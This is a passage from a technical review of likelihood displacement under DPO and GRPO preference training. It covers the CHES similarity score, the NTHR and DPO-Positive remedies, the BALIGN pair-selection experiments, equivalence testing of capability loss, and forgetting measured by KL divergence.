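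A small example with two-number vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Suppose the first number records that a token is a short reply and the second how affirmative it is, so that "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (1, −1) and "Never" is (1, −2). DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one, which is (0, 1). If the token vectors stay fixed, a unit step changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Starting from probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the model ends at 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss. But because the two replies differ mainly in how negative they are, moving away from "Never" also moves $h$ towards "Yes".

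Yuan and colleagues prove an apparently opposite result, that the chosen token always gains probability when responses are one token long. Their proof freezes the hidden vectors, trains only the output layer, and starts from a model that gives several tokens equal probability. Under those assumptions, the logits can change independently of one another. Razin and colleagues' analysis lets the hidden vectors change, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning, and their experiments confirm that the chosen token can then lose probability.

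The size of a fall in the chosen answer's probability is a poor guide to its harm. In the largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" without the capital. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, as in OLMo's shift from "No" to "Yes".

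### Longer responses and similar pairs

In longer responses the hidden vectors at every position matter. Razin and colleagues treat these vectors as if training could adjust them directly, a common simplification in theoretical work, and derive a score for how risky a pair is. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the sum for the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

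$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score means the rejected response overlaps strongly with the chosen one, relative to the chosen response's overlap with itself. Computing the score takes only one run of the model over each response and no training.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the two final hidden vectors predicted this displacement. Two responses can therefore look different and still be a risky pair for a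 particular model. The raw score also depends on length, because nearly all hidden vectors in current models have positive inner products with each other, and a long rejected response adds more of these products.

Probability can fall unevenly within a response. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of responses that differ in one token partway through. The probabilities of the tokens before the difference do not change, the chosen token at the difference becomes more probable, and the shared tokens after it become less probable. They confirmed this pattern by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more probable when it consisted only of the label, but less probable when the same words followed both labels, and it fell further when there were more of these words. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing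 directions, while those for some of the identical words after them were almost parallel.

This evidence supports the role of shared tokens better than it supports the exact condition. In the experiments where the chosen response's probability fell, the measured inner product was not large enough to predict the fall. Yuan and colleagues think the small-step approximation was too loose.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few outlier tokens cause a significant part of displacement. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same total loss can have different effects depending on how it is distributed. Suppose a chosen response of 200 tokens loses 20 in log-probability, which makes the whole response about 500 million times less probable. If the loss is spread evenly, each token keeps about 90 per cent of its probability,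 and the model may write much the same text. If the entire loss falls on one token, the model will almost never write that token there, which could change the answer.

### How training for refusals produced compliance

Razin and colleagues found catastrophic displacement in a realistic safety task. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. For each request, the model generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and when both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

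After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both tended to have high similarity scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

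The models had generated these responses themselves, so on-policy data do not protect completely. Sampling from the model keeps the rejected tokens reasonably probable, which weakens the squeeze at each position. But it may also produce two similar responses and strengthen the coupling between them.

Probability can also move to an unintended answer when the chosen responses do gain. Jian and colleagues asked a small model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They then trained it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones, leaving out the response that originally had the highest probability. The probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell, as intended, but the omitted response also became more probable. This is an example of squeezing, which describes where probability goes, without displacement, which describes what happens to the chosen response.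 Some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the two as the same thing.

### Wrong answers in a GRPO group

GRPO has a version of the same problem because it also pushes some responses down. As noted earlier, a GRPO update sometimes barely raises the probability of correct responses, or even lowers it. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement, and their definition includes correct responses whose log-probability rises by less than a small threshold.

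Their analysis extends Razin and colleagues' result from a pair of responses to a group. Training against wrong responses holds down the probability of a correct one when their hidden vectors are similar to its own, and training towards other correct responses raises it for the same reason. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* derives a similar result for models that learn to use a search tool.

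Deng and colleagues also turn the analysis into a score for each token in a wrong response:

$$s_j = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,j}\; h_k \cdot h_j$$

The sum runs over every position $k$ in every correct response to the same question. The hidden vectors at the two positions are $h_k$ and $h_j$, and the weight $\alpha_{k,j}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are there. A high score means penalising token $j$ will hold back the probability of the correct responses. The remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces or removes the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. NTHR sets this threshold for each question, based on how strongly the correct responses raise one another's probability.

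In one example, the task is to count the odd numbers among the primes below 30. The correct answer is 9. A wrong response lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8. The highest-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are part of a sound method that the correct responses also use.

In single-update tests, removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens increased the gain in the correct responses' log-probability for all questions. Removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little, so the benefit came from selecting the right tokens rather than just from penalising fewer of them. Deng and colleagues then trained models on mathematics problems and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests:

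| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The averages all improve, but they rest on few questions. Two of the five tests, AIME and AMC, have only 30 and 40 problems. With the 3-billion-parameter model, NTHR solved one more AIME problem and five more AMC problems than GRPO. Those six problems more than account for its higher average, and it did worse on two of the larger tests. The main benchmark comparison also doesn't include a version that selects tokens at random. The evidence for selecting tokens this way is therefore stronger for the probabilities of correct answers than for test scores. All five tests measure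 the skill the training was meant to improve, so they do not show whether the method protects other abilities.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and defines a score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

### Remedies that still train on whole responses

Most remedies for displacement in DPO leave the training signal on every token. The simplest adds a reward for keeping the chosen response probable. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss for one pair is

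$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta m - \lambda \max\left(0,\, -\Delta(y_w)\right)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With beta at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, log-probability changes of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one still give a loss of 0.47, as under DPO. Changes of −4 and −9, which DPO treats as equally good, now give 1.70, which is worse than the 0.69 at the start of training. RPO adds an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen response, which applies whether or not that response has fallen.

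Both methods put more weight on $g_w$, so the chosen response can gain probability despite a larger overlap, but they don't reduce the overlap. In the earlier numerical example, doubling the weight on the chosen response changes its log-probability by $+3C$ instead of $-C$. But the rejected response's log-probability now changes by $+C$ instead of $-4C$, because raising the chosen response's probability also raises the rejected one's. The margin still grows, though more slowly. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, DPO-Positive and other methods with a likelihood term consistently raised the probability of the chosen responses, while plain DPO tended to lower the probability of both responses.

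Yang and colleagues' method, DPO-Shift, changes the same balance by multiplying the rejected response's term by a number below 1. They prove that whenever the gradients overlap in the usual way, this makes the chosen response more likely than it would be under DPO, but the model separates the two responses less well. They recommend a multiplier close to 1.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) instead limits how far training pushes the two responses apart. Its loss is $(m - 1/(2\beta))^2$, which is zero when the margin $m$ reaches a fixed target. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO stops pushing at a margin of 5, where DPO still pushes about three quarters as hard as it did at the start. This prevents prolonged pushing on pairs that the model already separates. But the loss depends only on the margin, so log-probability changes of −4 for the preferred response and −9 for the rejected one give the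 same loss as changes of +2 and −3. Razin and colleagues found that displacement also occurs under IPO.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences (2026)* replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO's loss. Many divergences apply a function $f$ to the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if $f$ is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. The KL divergence does not meet this condition, because its function, $f(t) = t \log t$, is lowest at about 0.37. The paper's alternative loss reduced displacement in experiments, although the proof does not show that the condition is sufficient.

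Filtering removes the overlap by discarding pairs whose two responses are similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. Filtering loses most of the data. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and follows a training curriculum, and it outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term in a comparison on UltraFeedback.

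Unlike these methods, Ren and Sutherland's remedy directly targets the squeeze on improbable tokens. They include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning before DPO. This makes the rejected tokens more probable, so pushing them down later squeezes the other tokens less. Before DPO, the model trained this way lost slightly more often than it won against a standard one. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. The test covers one small model and one dataset of conversations, but it changes only the starting point for DPO, so it is fairly direct evidence that squeezing does harm.

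### Displacement and capability loss

Displacement of the chosen responses can lead to capability loss, but either can occur without the other. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves instruction-following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in general-purpose training. A request for a holiday itinerary has many good answers, and a model can still write one of them after the itinerary in the dataset has become less probable.

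*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to reports that DPO can harm reasoning in mathematics, on the grounds that only a few responses to mathematical problems are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution is therefore more likely to move to a wrong one than in tasks with many good responses. This could plausibly cause capability loss, but a fall in the chosen solution's probability does not establish this, because the probability may have moved to another correct solution. The refusal experiment does not establish it either, because the models got worse at the behaviour that the training was supposed to strengthen.

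The same coupling can damage an ability without any displacement. If $g'$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer to some unrelated prompt, a small DPO step changes that log-probability by approximately

$$C\left(g' \cdot g_w - g' \cdot g_l\right)$$

The unrelated answer loses probability whenever its gradient overlaps more with the rejected response's gradient than with the chosen one's. The DPO loss does not prevent this, and it can happen even while the chosen response becomes more likely. A likelihood term such as DPO-Positive's protects only the chosen responses in the dataset, so a model can avoid displacement completely and still lose a skill that the preference data does not cover.

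## Measured capability loss after DPO-style training

DPO's measured effect on general capabilities ranges from losses of several points to clear gains. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger losses on standard tests in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the 43,835 helpfulness pairs or the 42,537 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. Each run updated all the model's parameters over three passes through the data, with beta at 0.1. The table gives scores before and after training on the harmlessness pairs. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

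| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 65.66 | 73.49 | 73.00 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 74.12 | 76.37 | 73.53 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 79.86 | 89.51 | 88.74 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 60.98 | 84.15 | 84.15 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.57 | 84.08 | 80.74 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.44 | 81.52 | 80.03 |

After harmlessness training, Llama lost 5.42 points on average and Qwen lost 1.49, although both models trained on the same data with the same settings. Helpfulness training lowered Llama's average by about as much (5.35 points) and Qwen's by more (2.31), and it affected different skills. Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 3.34 points after harmlessness training but by only 0.23 after helpfulness training. Its HumanEval score stayed level after harmlessness training but fell by 4.88 points after helpfulness training. Kim and colleagues do not report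 the spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

### Fewer pairs or better pairs

BALIGN tries to reduce capability loss by choosing which pairs to train on. It does not change the DPO loss function, so it still trains on every token of the selected responses. Kim and colleagues, who propose the method, compared it with training on all the pairs, on a random 5 per cent, and on 5 per cent chosen by other selection methods. One of these, Selective DPO, keeps the pairs that are easiest for models trained on other parts of the dataset.

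The first number in each cell below is the fall in the five-test average. The second is the alignment gain, the rise in the percentage of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | Llama, harmlessness | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 / 8.67 | 5.35 / 3.76 | 1.49 / 8.06 | 2.31 / 3.33 |
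| Random 5% | 1.08 / 7.00 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 1.13 / 1.92 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.13 / 8.37 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.41 / 10.53 | 5.18 / 5.64 | 3.42 / 8.91 | 2.19 / 3.37 |

Training Llama on a random 5 per cent of the harmlessness pairs avoided 4.34 of the 5.42 points lost with the full dataset, and BALIGN avoided 4.49. Most of the protection in this case came from training on less data, which meant about 50 updates instead of 1,000. BALIGN had a clearer advantage in alignment gain, where it beat both the random sample and the full dataset.

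In the other three settings, random selection achieved between 58 and 73 per cent of BALIGN's reduction in the loss. The gap between the two methods was widest for Llama on the helpfulness pairs, and much of that gap comes from one small test. After training on the random sample, Llama solved 12 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, which accounts for 70 per cent of its average loss.

Training on fewer pairs did not always reduce the loss, however. Selective DPO also used 5 per cent of the data, but Llama lost almost as much capability as it did with the full dataset. In harmlessness training, Qwen lost more than twice as much as it did with the full dataset. The loss therefore depends on which pairs are chosen as well as how many.

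BALIGN scores each pair on three features and keeps the pairs with the lowest combined risk.

The first feature is the reference margin, the difference between the reference model's average per-token log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Kim and colleagues regard large margins in either direction as risky. If the model already strongly favours the chosen response, it learns little from training, but its parameters still change. If it strongly favours the rejected response, reversing that preference requires a large change. For Llama, BALIGN gives positive margins three times the weight of negative ones.

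The second feature is the difference in length. If $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average changes in log-probability per token for the two responses, the DPO margin splits into two parts:

$$m = \bar r\,(T_w - T_l) + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar T$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the two changes and $\bar T$ the mean of the two lengths. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The margin grows by 4, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

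The third feature is word overlap with a sample of general-capability data. BALIGN measures this overlap with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with high overlap are more likely to interfere with existing skills.

To test each feature separately, they ranked the HH-RLHF pairs by it, split the ranking into five equal buckets, and trained a separate Llama model on each bucket. Each table cell again shows the capability loss followed by the alignment gain.

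| Feature | Safest bucket | Second | Third | Fourth | Riskiest bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.52 / 4.02 | 0.84 / 3.33 | 3.48 / 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 2.19 / 3.12 |
| Word overlap | 0.95 / 3.80 | 1.43 / 3.93 | 0.73 / 3.42 | 0.84 / 2.61 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The buckets are the same size, so the number of pairs cannot explain the differences between them. Capability loss is most strongly related to the reference margin. The riskiest fifth of pairs by that measure caused a loss of 3.48 points, more than four times the loss from any other fifth. The loss also tends to grow with the length difference, though less regularly. Contrary to the argument about interference, it does not tend to grow with word overlap, which instead predicts a smaller alignment gain.

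The lowest-risk bucket for the reference margin cost only 0.08 points, so ordinary DPO on whole responses can leave these five abilities almost intact.

The evidence for BALIGN itself is less clear than the evidence from the bucket experiment. BALIGN's settings were tuned on held-out questions from the same kinds of test used to evaluate it, whereas random selection has no settings to tune. In addition, the alignment gain measures how the model ranks existing replies, which may not match the quality of the replies it writes.

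### One training run, three different outcomes

An average over several tests can hide a severe loss on one task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings. In about two thirds of them, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one a shortened version without its figures and dates. In the rest, the chosen response called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three tasks, with 160 questions each:

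- Extraction: find the company, section and date in a passage and return them in JSON.
- Tool calls: write a JSON request that names the right tool and company.
- Routing: reply with one of five fixed labels and nothing else.

The training loss was a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen response. Yuan trained with eight different random seeds and fixed the analysis plan before seeing the results for six of them.

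The plan relied on equivalence testing. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a change of zero. If they do not, the ability may be intact, or the test may have been too small to detect a loss. An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is small. The researcher first sets the largest acceptable change, here 5 points in either direction, and concludes that the ability is intact only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that range. This amounts to two one-sided tests, one for a loss of 5 points or more and one for a gain of that size. A measured change of −1 with an interval from −8 to +6 would not be significant in an ordinary test, but it would fail the equivalence test.

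Yuan calculated one interval from the variation between training runs and another by resampling the questions. To pass, a task needed both intervals within the range and at least seven of the eight runs within 5 points of the starting score.

| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
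| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed. Tool calls narrowly failed because one of the two intervals extends beyond −5. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is probably real. Routing got much worse in every run, with final scores between 48.75 and 76.88. The verdicts are the same for the six runs Yuan had not seen when finalising the plan.

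Exact-match scoring nearly led to a false finding of capability loss in extraction. Partway through training, it put average accuracy at 61.6 per cent. The model had begun writing "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8 per cent when the scorer accepted both forms. The model could still find the right section, though the change could matter to software that needs the exact string.

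The routing result would still be poor under more lenient scoring. At the end of training, 10.6 per cent of the replies were not valid labels, and another 25.8 per cent were valid labels for the wrong category. The invalid labels included plausible inventions such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Invalid labels peaked midway through training, while wrong categories kept increasing on average.

At least 96 per cent of the growth in the preference margin came from suppressing the rejected responses. The chosen responses stayed about as probable as before, probably because of the supervised term, so preventing likelihood displacement in the training pairs did not protect routing. In the compressed 4-bit model that Yuan trained, a margin of 7 means that each rejected token became, on average, about a million times less probable. The same adapters gave a margin of about 3 on the uncompressed model,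 so margins are hard to compare between set-ups.

The experiment cannot show that this suppression caused the routing loss, because the supervised term and the push towards the chosen responses changed the same parameters, and Yuan did not run a version without the supervised term. The probabilities of the correct answers are also not a reliable guide to the loss of accuracy. Their log-probability per token fell only modestly more for routing (1.47) than for tool calls (1.04), while accuracy fell by 30.16 points for routing and 3.52 for tool calls.

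Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is so unlike the long analyses that the training favoured. Three tasks are too few to test this idea, particularly since extraction also had an advantage. At least 81 of its 160 questions involved a company and filing section that also appeared in the source material for the preference data. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. There was still a 30-point loss, even though only 0.034 per cent of the parameters were trained.

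### Reasoning and the strength of training

Mathematics scores are often among the first to fall. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a preference method that uses a response's average log-probability per token as its reward and needs no reference model. The paper compared models trained with several preference methods against the supervised models they started from. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, tended to fall and varied more between methods than scores on any other test. MMLU scores fell slightly, while scores on ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag generally improved. SimPO retained knowledge on MMLU about as well as DPO. The paper cautions that differences between models, datasets and objectives made the results hard to interpret.

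Preference training can also reduce a model's mathematical accuracy even when it targets mathematics. On GSM8K, Jian and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 36.3 to 44.3 per cent, and that DPO then lowered it to 35.4 per cent, below its original score. LLaMA-3.2-1B fell only from 50.5 to 49.6 per cent in the same DPO stage.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.1. Pollanen measured reasoning with three logic questions, scoring each by the difference in average log-probability per token between a correct answer and a wrong one.

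For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final preference margin and the logic score was −0.91, so the runs that best separated the preference pairs were the worst at logic. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27. Mistral's average logic score was above zero at only three values of beta, between 0.008 and 0.012, and near those values a different random seed could change the score's sign.

Three questions are a very narrow measure of reasoning. The main results also compare models trained at different values of beta with one another, not with the model before DPO, so they do not show how much ability DPO removed. Standard tests can give different results. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy, for example, was highest at a beta of 0.02, where its average logic score was just below zero.

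Pollanen also reports lasting damage from a high beta. Models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 had an average logic score of −0.12, compared with +0.29 for models trained for 200 steps at 0.01 alone. But the first group trained for twice as long, and there was no run of 400 steps at 0.01 to compare it with, so the extra training could explain the difference just as well.

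Pollanen describes a higher beta as putting stronger pressure on the model, whereas it is usually described as keeping the model closer to the reference model. The DPO multiplier, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, is partly consistent with both descriptions. At a margin $m$ of zero, the multiplier is ten times as large for a beta of 0.1 as for a beta of 0.01. At a margin of 50, it is less than a fifth as large, because the loss at the higher beta is already close to zero. Kim and colleagues varied beta from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that larger values generally preserved more of the model's general abilities, which fits the usual description. There is probably no single safe value, since the effect also depends on the model and on how long training lasts.

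### Training with little loss, or a gain

DPO can also improve general capabilities. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which had had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, on five public preference datasets. The model's overall benchmark average rose from 45.04 to between 45.78 and 48.27, depending on the dataset.

| Test | Before DPO | Lowest after DPO | Highest after DPO |
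|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7.55 | 8.99 | 14.20 |
| HumanEval | 40.24 | 40.85 | 50.12 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25.94 | 25.78 | 27.10 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 37.04 | 35.85 | 37.83 |

Training on the code preference dataset gave the best HumanEval score and the worst MuSR score, so even these runs involved small trade-offs. The starting point may partly explain the contrast with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model had already been through extensive preference training, so it had less to gain from preference data, and more to lose, than a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning.

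Results for older models in the same family were less consistent. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that DPO raised its new model's average from 54.0 to 57.7. For the earlier OLMo-7B, two of the seven scores fell steeply after DPO, from 25.0 to 9.0 and from 35.7 to 16.6. The plain mean of all seven fell from 50.0 to 46.0, although the table gives averages of 49.3 before DPO and 49.1 after. The developers trained the newer model with an improved recipe, so the comparison does not show which difference between the models explains the results.

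One way to limit capability loss is replay, which mixes general-purpose examples into the new training data. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used replay when teaching Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of 265 articles. They first continued pretraining the model on text about the articles, then used preference training to improve its recall of the material. The average score over six standard tests fell by 6.3 points in the pretraining stage and by 0.8 in the preference stage. Their preference method modifies DPO, but plain DPO and the other variants they tried had similarly small effects on these tests.

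Nearly half the preference pairs in that experiment were replay. In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, replay made up about a tenth of the pairs and the loss was 1.3 points. These two results don't show that more replay means less forgetting, because the data and learning rates also differed. Yamamoto and Kawahara say that replay contributed to the stability, but they did not run a comparison without it.

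The replay pairs came from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, the same source that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.35 points in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Those pairs are therefore not harmful in every setting. The replay experiment used a tenth of the learning rate and one epoch instead of three, though the two studies also started from different models.

Plain DPO did harm despite good scores on standard tests. About two thirds of the rejected responses in the article experiment were factually correct, so DPO was training the model against knowledge it had just acquired. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy on questions about the articles fell from 56.21 to 47.01 per cent by the end of training, but at a quarter of that rate it ended at 56.27. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute part of the damage to formatting errors, because the share of replies in the required answer format fell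 to between 59 and 84 per cent in plain DPO runs. Their modified method, which reverses the preference when the rejected response is correct, reached a best accuracy of 59.17 per cent.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second round of DPO erases what the first one taught. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, in both orders, using four datasets. They measured the percentage of held-out pairs for which the trained model favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50 per cent means no overall change. The table shows the results for the first objective.

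| Dataset | First objective, then second | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |

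The second stage reversed much of the first stage's effect in some cases and slightly reinforced it in others. On UltraFeedback, the objectives overlapped so much that training on instruction-following alone brought the honesty score to 84.3 per cent. These figures measure learned preferences, so they are not direct evidence about mathematics or coding, but they show that further DPO does not always cause forgetting.

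Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the gradients of the two objectives pointed in opposite directions. The gradients were almost exactly at right angles in every run, including those with substantial forgetting. This counts against a simple conflict between the objectives but does not rule out interference, because the researchers took only five to eight measurements per run, and slight opposition between large gradients can add up over hundreds of steps.

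### What the size of the loss depends on

The best-supported influences on capability loss are the choice of pairs and the model. The bucket experiment varied the pairs while holding their number fixed, and the comparison of Llama and Qwen varied the model while holding the data fixed. The evidence on length differences is a little weaker, because a pair with a large difference must contain at least one long response, and long responses may also differ in content. Beta matters too, but its effect varies between models. Task format is a plausible explanation for the routing failure, but nobody has tested it separately. The choice of scoring rule can also create an apparent loss or hide a real one in an average.

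None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on every token. They compare different sets of pairs, models, objectives or values of beta, and all spread the training signal over whole responses. Selecting 5 per cent of the pairs also differs from selecting 5 per cent of the token positions within each pair. To test token granularity, researchers would need to train the same model on the same pairs three times, with the signal on all positions, on selected positions and on an equal number of random positions, then compare capabilities at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Without the random positions, a benefit from selecting tokens could come from training on less, as most of BALIGN's protection did for Llama on the harmlessness pairs.

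## What group-based reinforcement learning loses and keeps

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet in the most careful comparisons it damages general capabilities far less than supervised fine-tuning does. This suggests that uniform credit alone is not enough to cause the damage seen in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can still cause losses, a few of which are large.

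### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They used either GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two. They measured forgetting on six older tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Under GRPO, scores on these tests stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on the older tests, and these were steepest when the new task was mathematics.

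They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

This measure averages over the original model's responses, whereas the KL penalty in GRPO averages over the trained model's. A developer can compute the measure without testing any of the old abilities.

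Most of the evidence for this link comes from a toy problem. Shenfeld and his co-authors trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured the accuracy it lost on clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both training methods and explained 96 per cent of the variation. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, explained 93 per cent, but measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71 per cent.

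In the toy problem, the researchers also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended more on the outputs the model learned to produce than on the training algorithm.

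To find out why GRPO moves the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Method | Source of training responses | Pushes wrong responses down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current model | yes | less |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | current model | no | less |
| Supervised fine-tuning | another model | no | more |
| SimPO | other models | yes | more |

1–0 REINFORCE gives every correct sample a coefficient of 1 and ignores the wrong ones. On-policy data explains the difference in forgetting between the methods, because forgetting varies with the source of a method's data rather than with whether it uses negative coefficients.

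Each of the four methods also gives every token in a response the same coefficient. This whole-response credit therefore cannot explain why two of them forgot more, and it does not produce severe forgetting by itself. None of the four used token-level credit, so the experiment does not show whether it would reduce forgetting further. The experiment also covers only one task and one model of modest size.

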